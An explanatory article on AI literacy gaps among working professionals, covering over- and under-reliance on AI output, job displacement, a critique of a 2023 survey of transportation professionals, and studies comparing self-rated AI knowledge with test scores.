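# AI literacy gaps among working professionals: wrong decisions, lost jobs and what training can do

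## AI literacy and the two risks of lacking it

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to use artificial intelligence systems, judge their output and decide when not to use them. The term comes from education research. It became a practical matter for employers after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and office workers gained a tool that could draft a letter or summarise a contract on request.

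Professionals who lack AI literacy may make wrong decisions about AI, and they may lose their jobs. These are separate problems because they hurt different people, depend on choices made by different people, and have to be confirmed with largely different evidence. Training may therefore not be the remedy for both.

### What the term covers

Long and Magerko (2020), two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, give a widely used definition of AI literacy in *What is AI Literacy?* They describe it as "a set of competencies that enables individuals to critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate with AI, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They reviewed 150 documents, including university syllabuses, textbooks, opinion polls and studies of common misconceptions, and drew from them seventeen competencies grouped under five questions: what AI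 is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. They do not require coding, arguing that most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it and that a coding prerequisite keeps learners away.

For someone at work, AI literacy means understanding how AI systems work, being able to use them, and judging when to trust them. Understanding them includes knowing that they learn from data and that the choice of training examples affects the results. Long and Magerko's fifth competency is the important one for judging when to trust them. It is the ability to tell which problems AI handles well and which it handles badly, and to use that knowledge to choose between AI and human skill.

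These abilities come apart easily. A statistician may understand the machinery and never have used a chatbot for real work, while a heavy user may have no idea where the tool fails. Most of the seventeen competencies concern understanding, and none of them is about wording a request or checking a draft, which is unsurprising for a paper from 2020. Judgement also goes out of date. Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction, and parts of that list have aged badly. (The European Union's AI Act has a legal definition of its own, tied to a duty on employers.)

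### Why a fluent answer can be false

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and writes answers to requests. Developers train the model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make its next predictions slightly better. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other software rate as good. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects a piece, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

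That basic loop does not look up facts. Much of the output is true anyway, because predicting text well takes a great deal of information about the world. Errors are more likely on subjects that the training text barely covered. Suppose a user asks what year a small town adopted its parking rules. The model might give 2011 a probability of 30% and 2012 a probability of 25%, with the rest spread over other years. It may then answer "2011" in the same tone it would use to date the French Revolution, even though the year is a guess. References and court citations are especially prone to such errors because their format is very regular but the names and numbers in them are close to arbitrary.

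Developers have made such errors rarer, partly by connecting models to search engines and documents and partly by training them to admit uncertainty. But a user who has seen fifty correct answers in a row has less reason to check the next one.

Long and Magerko describe the "Eliza effect", in which a system produces complex-looking results by simple means and people credit it with far more intelligence than it has. Modern language models are not simple, but readers have a related habit of treating their fluency as a sign of knowledge. A person who writes fluently about pipe insulation or contract law usually knows something about it, but fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge when the writer is a language model.

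### Wrong decisions

Joan, an invented example, handles claims for a home insurer. Her employer gives her an assistant built on a large language model, which reads policies and drafts decisions. One draft denies cover for a burst pipe under an exclusion that applies only to floods. Joan signs the letter, and the customer pays for a new floor. Accepting wrong AI output in this way is called over-reliance. After the complaint arrives, Joan stops reading the assistant's notes. She misses a correct note that another family's policy covers temporary housing, and that family pays its own hotel bill. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI output or never consulting it.

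In both cases the loss falls mostly on someone who never saw the tool, as it would on a physician's patients or the drivers on a road that an engineer designed. The professional can also be fined or dismissed, but generally later and only if somebody notices the error.

Over-reliance has several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice with too little checking. Joan might also have been in a hurry, or she might not have known the policy well enough to spot the mistake however carefully she read. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a course on AI could plausibly make her more suspicious of the draft but would not teach her insurance.

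Joan needs calibration, a match between how far she trusts the tool and how often it is right. An overall impression of the tool is not enough. Suppose the assistant is right 98 times in 100 about policy dates and 70 times in 100 about exclusions, and Joan sees equal numbers of each. If she trusts everything it produces at 84%, she matches its average accuracy but trusts it too little on dates and too much on exclusions, so she wastes time checking dates and lets faulty exclusions through.

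Even if Joan is perfectly calibrated, she must also weigh the loss an error would cause against the cost of checking. If *p* is the chance of an error, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of a check that would catch it, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For an exclusion that could wrongly cost a customer $5,000, the expected loss is 0.30 × $5,000, or $1,500, and a check would use perhaps $10 of Joan's time, so she should check. For a date whose error would cost $20 to correct, the expected loss is only 0.02 × $20, or 40 cents, so she should not.

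Joan bears *c*, but the customer bears *L*. If her manager counts claims closed per hour, she has a reason to check too little even when she knows exactly how unreliable the assistant is. Some wrong decisions about AI are therefore not caused by a lack of literacy.

### Lost jobs

Now suppose the assistant works well and halves the time each claim takes. The insurer employs twelve handlers and receives no more claims than before. Over a year it leaves four vacancies unfilled, then cuts Joan's post. No customer has lost anything, but Joan has suffered displacement, which means losing a job, or not being hired, because AI does the work or because fewer people can do it with AI.

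More AI literacy might have saved Joan's job if the insurer chose her because she was slow with the assistant. But she could equally have been the best user in the office and have held the post that was easiest to close. Even if she was chosen for being slow, more skill might only have moved the loss to a colleague.

Displacement is also different from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Claims handling may be highly exposed, but the insurer could respond by cutting staff, by keeping everyone and answering customers faster, or by lowering prices and winning enough business to hire. The consultancy McKinsey similarly distinguishes what technology could automate from what employers actually adopt. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to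 new jobs, with a range of six million to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. They also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Such a wide range is a good reason not to read exposure figures as forecasts of layoffs.

The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year to 27%, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). In a survey of 1,000 people by the career-services firm Resume Now, 35% worried that weak AI skills could put their job security at risk, according to Human Resources Director's *Nearly half of workers say their AI skills aren't keeping pace* (2026).

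Far fewer people say they have already lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 employed US adults in the summer of 2026 and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to it. Dixon acknowledges that workers often cannot know why they lost a job and that nobody in the sample was unemployed. The second limitation seems more serious, because the 3% excludes anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another.

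### How common AI use and training are

Gallup asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI in their work. Its latest figures, for August 2026, are in *Artificial Intelligence*, an indicator page it keeps up to date. The August 2025 figures are in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

| How often US employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
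| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

A little under half of employees use AI at work less than a few times a year or not at all. Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Forty-nine percent of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but only 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for doing so.

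Counting users overstates how much of the working day involves AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which follows tools that produce text, images or code. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used such tools for their jobs, but the tools accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend roughly a seventh of their work time using these tools. Among workers who use AI on the job, 30% had not used it in the previous week, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

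Training has not kept up with AI use, though the evidence here is less direct. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC published its yearly survey of workers. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) reports that AI use rose by 10 percentage points while access to learning resources fell by eight. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) reports that, of 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions, 64% now use AI at work and 51% have the learning and development resources they need, down from 59%. Those resources cover learning of every kind, so the fall is not a measure of AI training.

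*The Path to AI Fluency* (Google/Ipsos, February 2026) asked a narrower question of a random sample of working US adults and found a much lower number. Just 14% of employees said their organisation had offered AI-related training in the previous twelve months, while 65% had at least some interest in receiving it. Google sells AI tools and paid for the poll, so some caution is warranted about how it framed the subject. Still, 14% is low enough that even a large error would leave most employees without an offer of training.

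### What a randomised trial can show

In the same poll, workers whose employers offer both AI tools and guidance are 4.5 times more likely to be what Ipsos classes as "AI fluent". The guidance may well have made them fluent, but firms with many technically confident staff may also be more likely to write guidance, or keen employees may seek out such firms. Researchers usually cannot determine which caused which from a survey taken at a single point in time. They can adjust for factors they measured, such as age, education or industry, but keenness is hard to measure.

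A randomised trial gets around this by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers picks 100 at random for a half-day course. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of keen and reluctant handlers, and of good and bad ones, and will also be similar in traits nobody recorded. Each handler then decides one test claim with a known right answer. If the trained group does better by more than chance would explain, the course caused the improvement.

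Chance can explain a sizable difference between small groups. Suppose 12% of the trained handlers and 18% of the others make wrong decisions. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that six-point difference is about ten points either way, so the course might have had no effect or even done harm. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about three points, and we can be fairly confident that the course helped.

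A trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI assistant tests the assistant, but its results are easy to mistake for evidence about AI literacy. To test AI training, researchers have to give everyone the same assistant and randomly assign only some of them to training.

Even a well-designed trial covers only one course, one tool and one set of tasks, and the tool may have changed by the time the results appear. A trial also cannot measure how many workers lack training, which requires a survey. Testing whether training protects workers from displacement is harder still. Researchers would have to choose at random which workers to train, then follow both groups for years. If the trained workers kept their jobs more often, researchers would still need to find out whether training had reduced the total number of jobs lost or only shifted the losses to untrained workers.

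## The 2023 survey of US transportation professionals

Transportation planners and engineers now have to decide whether to use AI for tasks such as timing traffic signals and finding damaged road surfaces. In *How do transportation professionals perceive the impacts of AI applications in transportation?*, Qian, Polimetla and colleagues (2024) warned that professionals who know little about AI could make bad decisions about it and could also lose their jobs. They recommended training, including workshops and conference sessions that show successful uses. Their evidence was a survey, to their knowledge the first on how the profession views AI.

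### Who took part

Qian and colleagues collected answers from January to May 2023. They gathered email addresses at state, county and city transportation departments, regional planning organisations and transit agencies across the 48 contiguous states. They wrote to two or three leaders at each agency and asked them to forward the questionnaire to colleagues. They also advertised it through mailing lists and professional associations, and approached some consultants they knew. They did not pay participants.

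This produced a convenience sample, meaning the researchers surveyed people they could reach instead of drawing names at random from a list of the whole profession. No such list exists, because there is no clear definition of a transportation professional. The researchers aimed for variety and warn readers not to assume that the proportions in their sample match those of the profession.

The abstract gives 354 responses and the main text gives 359. The difference does not affect the main analysis, which uses the 270 people who responded to all fourteen statements about AI's effects. The group was highly educated, with 96% holding a bachelor's degree and 71% a postgraduate degree. *AI Applications in Transportation and Equity* (Sanchez, Qian and Yan, 2024), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that 48% of respondents worked for government or public agencies and 26% for private firms.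 Another 19% were academics or students, so not all respondents were practitioners.

People curious about AI are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, which took a median of nine minutes. The researchers also wrote to agency leaders first, some of them in charge of research and innovation. If anything, I expect the whole profession to rate its AI knowledge lower than this sample did.

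### The two knowledge questions

Respondents rated their own knowledge twice on a scale from 1 (no knowledge) through 3 (moderate knowledge) to 5 (expert). The first rating was for AI concepts, such as machine learning, deep learning, neural networks and reinforcement learning. The second was for AI technologies, which covered computer vision, natural language processing, robotic systems and predictive analytics. The average across both ratings was about 2.4.

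Respondents felt slightly more familiar with the concepts than with the technologies. According to Sanchez and colleagues' counts, 51% chose 1 or 2 for concepts and 62% did so for technologies. Only 19% chose 4 or 5 for concepts, and 14% for technologies.

Each question combines four subjects in one rating, so a traffic modeller who produces forecasts every day but knows nothing about robots has to settle on some average of the two. More seriously, both questions are about how AI works and leave out the other parts of AI literacy, which are the ability to use it and the ability to judge when to trust it. An official who doesn't know what reinforcement learning is could still make a sensible decision about a pavement-inspection system if they asked the vendor how often it misses a crack and then checked the answer on some local roads.

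The ratings are also old. The survey opened about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most professionals had used a large language model at work, and neither question mentions chatbots. By the time the two papers came out, the researchers were using ChatGPT to improve their wording. A planner who gave a 2 in February 2023 may have since used such tools for hundreds of hours and might still give neural networks a 2.

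### How the researchers found four groups

Qian and colleagues wanted to know whether the profession contained distinct camps. They condensed the fourteen statements into three scores for each person: how much they expected AI to improve efficiency, how much they expected it to improve equity (fair access to transportation for different communities), and how concerned they were about its ethics. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups that aren't defined in advance.

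The method assumes that the sample contains a few hidden types of people, and that people of the same type tend to have similar scores. A program searches for the set of types that best accounts for all the scores. It also uses each respondent's scores, age, education and self-rated knowledge to estimate the probability that they belong to each type.

Suppose that someone of a given age, education and knowledge has a 50% chance of being type A and a 10% chance of being type B, and that their scores are ten times as common among type B as among type A. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for type A and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for type B, so this person is now twice as likely to be type B as type A. Each person has a probability of being in each group, and a group's size is the sum of those probabilities across all respondents.

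The researchers settled on four groups, with these characteristics:

| Group | Share of sample | Approximate number of people | Aged under 40 | Aged 40 or over | Postgraduate degree | Average self-rated AI knowledge (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 51.5% | 139 | 46% | 48% | 80% | 2.2 |
| Optimist | 25.6% | 69 | 54% | 41% | 61% | 2.6 |
| Pessimist | 14.1% | 38 | 31% | 64% | 66% | 2.3 |
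| Skeptic | 8.9% | 24 | 9% | 79% | 56% | 2.9 |
| Whole sample | 100% | 270 | 43% | 51% | 71% | 2.4 |

(The age columns do not add up to 100% because some people did not give their age.)

Optimists expected AI to improve both efficiency and equity. Pessimists expected little gain in efficiency and had more ethical concerns than average. Skeptics scored below average on all three measures, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a belief that AI will not change transportation much for better or worse.

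The labels are somewhat misleading because a score of zero on these measures is the sample's average, not a neutral opinion. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that AI can make transportation services more efficient and save money, so a "Neutral" person close to the average is mildly in favour of AI. The Skeptics' efficiency score was 0.44 below average, on a scale where most people fall between −1 and +1. I roughly estimate that this equals an answer of about 3.6 out of 5 on the efficiency statement, which is still closer to "somewhat agree" than to "neither agree nor disagree".

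The number of groups was partly a judgement call, because models with three or four groups fitted the data best. With three groups, ethical concern barely distinguished people, so the researchers chose four to give it a larger role. The Skeptics' most distinctive trait is unusually low ethical concern, so they might not have appeared as a separate group in the three-group model.

### Education, age and the Skeptics

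The Neutral group had the most postgraduate degrees and the lowest self-rated AI knowledge. About 68% of its members had an average self-rating below 3. A master's degree in planning or civil engineering evidently does not make people feel they know about AI. But the Neutrals' average was almost the same as the Pessimists' (2.22 against 2.27), so I don't think their ranking last matters much.

More surprisingly, the Skeptics rated their AI knowledge highest, although they were the oldest group and had the fewest postgraduate degrees. Qian and colleagues suggest that many of them had come across products sold as "AI" and had not yet seen those products make much difference. That is plausible, but the Skeptics may also have overestimated what they knew. The survey had no test questions, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

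Only about 24 respondents were Skeptics, too. If their ratings vary as much as the whole sample's, the margin of error on their average of 2.9 is roughly 0.4 either way, not counting uncertainty about who belongs in the group. Their true average could be close to everyone else's.

The paper's claim that more knowledge goes with more scepticism at every age is even weaker. In the statistical model, the link is about three times as strong for people under 40 as for older people, but the estimate for the younger group is based on only about two Skeptics.

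Sanchez and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same survey, writing that professionals who knew more about AI had more confidence in its ability to reduce bias. Their results do not support this. Knowledge had a statistically significant link with only one of the ten statements about equity and ethics they analysed, that proper use of AI can help reduce social inequality. The link between knowledge and the statement that AI can remove bias from government decisions was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

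### A percentage the wrong way round

Qian and colleagues' figures show more Optimists than Skeptics among respondents aged 40 or over, although they write that this group has nearly twice as many Skeptics as Optimists.

About 138 of the 270 respondents were 40 or over. They included 19 of the 24 Skeptics (79%) and 28 of the 69 Optimists (41%).

Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives the same result:

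P(Skeptic, given 40 or over) = P(40 or over, given Skeptic) × P(Skeptic) ÷ P(40 or over)

For Skeptics this is 0.7932 × 0.0886 ÷ 0.5113, or 13.7%. For Optimists it is 0.4097 × 0.2558 ÷ 0.5113, or 20.5%.

The "nearly double" matches a comparison of 79% with 41%, but those are the shares of Skeptics and Optimists who are older. The sentence is about the shares of older people who are Skeptics and Optimists. The two comparisons give different results because there are almost three times as many Optimists as Skeptics. The paper's other figures on age are correct: 88% of respondents under 40 were Neutrals or Optimists, and fewer than 2% were Skeptics. The error looks like a slip in one sentence of the 2024 version. The CV of Yan, one of the four researchers, lists a 2025 version in the journal *Transportation*, where the wording may be different.

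Even with the correction, older respondents were less positive than younger ones, but the gap is smaller than the sentence implies. Among those aged 40 or over, 69% were Neutrals or Optimists.

### The argument in five steps

The warning about decisions and jobs takes up a few sentences near the end of the paper. Laid out in full, the argument is:

1. Transportation professionals rate their knowledge of AI as low.
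2. They therefore know little about AI.
3. Because they know little, they may make wrong decisions about AI applications.
4. Because they know little, they may also miss out on AI's benefits and risk displacement.
5. Training would help, and workshops or conference sessions that show successful uses would be especially valuable.

The survey supports only the first step of the argument, and only for this sample in early 2023. Qian and colleagues write "may" and "could" throughout the passage on decisions and jobs, and they call for experiments on whether workshops and training sessions improve AI literacy. The argument is best read as a set of hypotheses from people who know the field.

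Sanchez and colleagues treat low self-ratings as low knowledge, going from "self-reported AI knowledge" to "low AI knowledge levels" within a few sentences. No question in the survey had a right answer, so modest experts and confident beginners could easily have given the same rating. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend that future studies use objective measures. The only other hint of a gap in the survey is that 88% of respondents agreed that the transportation community has a limited understanding of AI ethics. But that is an opinion about colleagues, and respondents who know little themselves may not judge this well.

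The researchers also did not record any decisions. Sanchez and colleagues describe a road-maintenance system that ranks roads by the data available on them. Poorer neighbourhoods may have less data, so their roads rank lower and receive less money. An official who did not know that AI systems depend on their data might approve the ranking without asking about this. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to give the same flawed ranking to officials with more and less AI knowledge and count how many in each group accepted it. Knowledge of the local roads might turn out to matter more than knowledge of AI.

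There is even less evidence on displacement. Some respondents worried in their comments that AI could lead to job losses and stagnant wages, but neither paper reports whether anyone lost a job or how employers chose whom to let go. Most respondents (86%) agreed that AI can automate routine tasks and make workers more productive. If they are right, an agency might need fewer people for routine work no matter how much its staff know about AI.

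Training could be worthwhile even if professionals know more than they think. Even a confident, well-informed engineer might learn from seeing how another city tested its signal-timing software.

### Different advice for younger and older professionals

Qian and colleagues recommend different training for different ages. They argue that professionals under 40 are very unlikely to be Skeptics, but that low AI knowledge could make them Pessimists. Training for this group should therefore fill gaps in their knowledge and connect AI theory with practice. Older professionals may have an outdated or stereotyped view of AI, so their training should bring their knowledge up to date. Qian and colleagues also say that older adults should be the main target of education and outreach.

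The advice for younger people is based on the finding that, among respondents under 40, those with higher self-rated knowledge were less likely to be Pessimists. But only about twelve Pessimists were under 40, and the researchers admit that cause and effect could run the other way, because young people who are hopeful about AI may be keener to study it.

I find the advice for older people harder to justify. The survey did not test whether anyone's knowledge was out of date, and the paper's figures imply that respondents aged 40 or over rated their own knowledge at 2.3 or 2.4 on average, close to the 2.4 for the whole sample. Larger surveys are a better guide to how AI knowledge varies with age. Older respondents did have a less favourable opinion of AI, but the Skeptics show that people can have such an opinion without knowing less about it.

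The same confusion affects the recommendation to show successful uses. If the Skeptics have seen only disappointing products, good examples might well change their minds, and might reduce under-reliance by leading an agency to try a tool it would otherwise have ignored. But a person who sees only successes learns little about where a tool fails and could trust it too much. An engineer choosing a pavement-inspection system needs to hear from both a city where it worked and a city that cancelled its contract. Trials, unlike a survey of attitudes, can show whether workshops built on successful uses help in practice.

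## Whether people who say they know little about AI do know little

The transportation professionals rated their AI knowledge at about 2.4 out of 5, but nobody tested them. To check whether such ratings are accurate, researchers have to give the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a test with right answers. The few researchers who have done this found that the two scores barely agree.

### The two kinds of question

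In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 Taiwanese schoolteachers and trainee teachers how far they agreed with statements about themselves, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The researchers could not mark answers on this self-rating scale as right or wrong.

The same teachers took a multiple-choice test. In one question, they had to choose which of four classroom tasks about a video game suited a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new outfits for the characters. The other tasks, such as listing the characters' abilities, need accuracy more than variety.

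Self-rating is cheaper than testing, and Lintner's systematic review found in mid-2024 that 13 of 16 AI literacy scales relied on it, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026). Researchers have since published more tests. GLAT has 20 questions on generative AI, and its developers checked it on university students. AICOS has 51 questions for adults in general. It also has a 12-question short form, on which the median German-speaking adult gets eight right.

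### How weakly ratings and test scores correlate

Verí pooled three studies that measured both self-ratings and test scores among German-speaking adults. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that scores rise exactly in step with self-ratings and 0 means that the ratings don't help predict the scores. The correlations in the three studies were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled figure was 0.055, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.16.

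These correlations are easier to understand as the probability that someone in the lower half of a group on one measure is also in the lower half on the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, that probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Measures compared | People | Correlation | Chance that someone in the lower half on one is in the lower half on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating and test, three German-language studies | 2,765 | 0.055 | 52% |
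| Self-rating and test of AI concepts, Taiwanese teachers | 288 | 0.24 | 58% |
| AICOS and another AI knowledge test | 514 | 0.58 | 70% |

Random guessing would give 50%. An employer who sent the lower-rated half of the staff on a course would therefore be only slightly better at finding the people who know least than one who chose staff at random.

The agreement between two AI tests in the last row rules out the explanation that such tests are mostly noise. The teachers' questionnaire and test were both somewhat imprecise, which weakens any correlation, but correcting for that would raise theirs only from 0.24 to about 0.3.

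The pooled figure is not very reliable. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest supplies 77% of the weight, and its published statistics are inconsistent. The article reports a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people and gives an 11% probability of a correlation that large arising by chance, but the probability should be about 2%. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107, but the margin of error is too wide for that figure to be useful.

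There is stronger evidence for the general finding that self-ratings are only weakly related to test scores. Zhang and colleagues, a separate team using different questions, compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of test score and found twelve correlations, all between 0.07 and 0.24. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, cite research showing that what people think they know is often unrelated, or only weakly related, to what they do know. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a student study, reports a correlation of −0.39, so students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower. But its statistics imply that it included only about a dozen students, so the result could easily be due to chance.

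The transportation professionals may still have known as little as they said. A correlation compares people within a group, so it cannot show whether the whole group knows little. If everyone knew almost nothing about AI and rated themselves 2 or 3 more or less at random, the correlation would be about zero, but their low average rating would still be about right.

The transportation survey also asked about named technical subjects, so it is most like the teachers' self-rating on AI concepts. That rating had the strongest link with the matching part of the test (0.24 in the table). The planners' ratings may therefore be slightly more informative than the pooled German figure suggests.

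### Ratings from librarians and health workers

The wording of a question can greatly change how people rate themselves. Lo surveyed academic library staff, mostly in the United States, in *Evaluating AI Literacy in Academic Libraries*. Asked to rate their understanding of AI concepts and principles from 1 to 5, 28% chose 1 or 2, 45% chose 3 and 27% chose 4 or 5. The counts give an average of almost exactly 3.

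Lo then asked about particular concepts, and the averages were 2.5 for machine learning, 1.9 for neural networks and 1.8 for deep learning, apparently on the same scale. Slightly fewer people answered these questions, but far too few dropped out to explain the lower averages. Librarians who felt moderately knowledgeable about AI felt much less knowledgeable when asked about technical terms.

The transportation survey used those same three terms in its question on AI concepts, so its lower average may reflect the question's vocabulary as much as any difference between planners and librarians. Lo did not test anyone and warns that the ratings may not match the staff's real understanding.

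*Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) appears to compare self-ratings with tested knowledge among 761 Nigerian health workers surveyed between December 2025 and March 2026. It reports that 59.1% could correctly define basic AI concepts in what it describes as an objective assessment, while 40.9% rated their own knowledge as low or very low.

Those percentages represent 450 and 311 people, which add up to the whole sample of 761. If one number came from a test and the other from a self-rating, some people would presumably have defined the concepts correctly and still rated themselves low, and others would have failed to define them but not rated themselves low. The two counts would then add up to the whole sample only by coincidence. That is possible, but only one value out of hundreds would complete the total.

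More likely, both numbers come from the self-rating question, and the paper describes everyone who answered above "low" as able to define the concepts. The abstract has a similar mix-up, giving the 40.9% as evidence that "objective knowledge" was limited. Until the researchers publish the underlying data, there isn't enough evidence to quote the 59.1% as a test result.

The questionnaire also tested knowledge with seven multiple-choice questions. Physicians averaged 4.1 correct answers, nurses 3.2 and administrative and technical staff 2.7. Rabiu and colleagues do not report how those scores correlate with self-rated knowledge, so it is unclear whether people who said they knew little scored lower.

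Their survey shows that people can rate their knowledge of AI low and still feel able to use it. Of the 761 people surveyed, 479 felt adequately prepared to use AI tools and 311 rated their knowledge low. Those figures add up to 790, so at least 29 people must have given both answers. The real overlap could be much larger.

### Which people rate themselves low

Zhang and colleagues sorted their 288 teachers into six groups, using a method closely related to the one that produced the Skeptics and Optimists in the transportation survey. In one group, 59 teachers rated themselves low but scored close to average on the test. Another 43 rated themselves high but scored below average, and 40 rated themselves fairly high and scored about as well as they thought. The other 146 gave themselves roughly average ratings.

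In a separate analysis of the 102 teachers who had never studied AI literacy, the researchers found a group of 30 who rated themselves low and scored low. No such group appeared in the full sample. Among the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy, the group of 38 who rated themselves low had average scores.

A low self-rating may therefore mean different things depending on whether the person has had AI training. Someone who has never studied AI and says they know little could well be right, while someone who says the same after taking a course may have learned how much more there is to know. The groups are small, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but an employer can ask about past training with one extra question.

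### Whether AI users know how well they are doing

Knowing facts about AI is different from knowing how well one works with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied the second kind of knowledge in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024). They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

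On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. They did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.7, and much better than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, who averaged 9.5. Asked afterwards how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone, they guessed 17.7 on average, so they overrated the tool as well as themselves. They also had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones.

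The researchers then ran a second experiment with 452 people, offering a small bonus for accurate estimates and including a group that worked without AI. The AI users and the group without AI both overestimated their scores by almost four problems. AI users solved 13.3 problems and estimated 17.1, while the group without AI solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6.

The safer conclusion from this work is that AI improved people's scores without improving their judgement of those scores. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, made a stronger claim in the headline of its article about the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second experiment does not support that headline, because people without AI overestimated just as much. The first experiment found more overestimation among AI users, but only by comparing them with participants from someone else's study.

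People also sometimes underestimate how well they will do. In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, they got 0.5 to 1 more questions right than they had predicted, whether or not they had used AI. The contrast with findings of overestimation could be due to different tasks, or to people predicting their scores rather than estimating them afterwards.

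Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but they measured AI literacy with a self-rating questionnaire. People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. This may simply be because some people rate themselves generously on both measures, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The results cannot show how accurately people who knew more about AI would have judged their performance, so they are not a warning against teaching people about AI.

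People who rated their technical understanding of AI low solved about as many problems with ChatGPT as people who rated it high. The correlation between self-rating and problems solved was close to zero (−0.06 in the first experiment and −0.04 in the second). People with low self-ratings also overestimated their results slightly less, but they were still far from accurate. Based on the published figures, someone whose self-rating was well below average (by one standard deviation) would have overestimated by about 2.7 problems instead of 3.5.

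### Tests can miss what matters at work

If self-ratings are poor evidence of knowledge, an employer might use a published test instead. A training programme for the US Navy shows why that can also disappoint. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, taught six short modules on using AI to two groups of 13 robotics trainees, most of whom had no university degree. The modules covered subjects such as data quality, bias and troubleshooting. Each began and ended with the same quiz, with a project in a simulated environment in between.

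Quiz scores rose clearly, but scores on general AI literacy tests, taken before and after the whole training, did not improve significantly in either group. The first group took an existing test almost unchanged, and the second took a version the researchers had revised heavily.

The conflict has several possible explanations. Trainees saw the same quiz questions twice, so they may have learned the answers without learning much else. The literacy tests may also have covered the wrong things. One question was which of four research fields is a subfield of AI, which a robot operator has little need to know. Other questions were out of date, including one whose "correct" answer was that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. In the second group, scores on questions about data fell after the course, which gave practice in handling data but did not stress the terminology.

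The samples are also too small to rule out a real improvement, because a moderately useful course could easily fail to produce a significant result with so few people. The paper's text reports that only three of the 13 trainees in the first group took the final test, but one of its tables lists 12.

Bogart and colleagues prefer questions set in a work scenario. In one, an AI model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and its developers are checking it against engineers' reports that often say only "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that the model may struggle to learn from such vague records. The researchers compared these questions with the revised literacy test to see which better predicted performance on three practical tasks:

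| Practical task | Correlation with revised literacy test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Selecting and labelling images to train a model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising a set of photographs | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The scenario questions did better on two of the three tasks. But only ten people completed everything, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the correlation of 0.70 is that high. The trainees also answered the scenario questions only after the course, so nobody knows whether training improves those scores. Scenario questions are a sensible idea, but they need to be tested in a much larger trial.

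Conventional tests can be useful. Verí describes a study in which 83 people took GLAT, rated their own ChatGPT skills and then did tasks with generative AI. GLAT scores predicted how well they did, and the self-ratings did not. But Zhang and colleagues point out that some GLAT questions depend on technical terms such as "tokenization", so a low score can mean that someone doesn't know the jargon.

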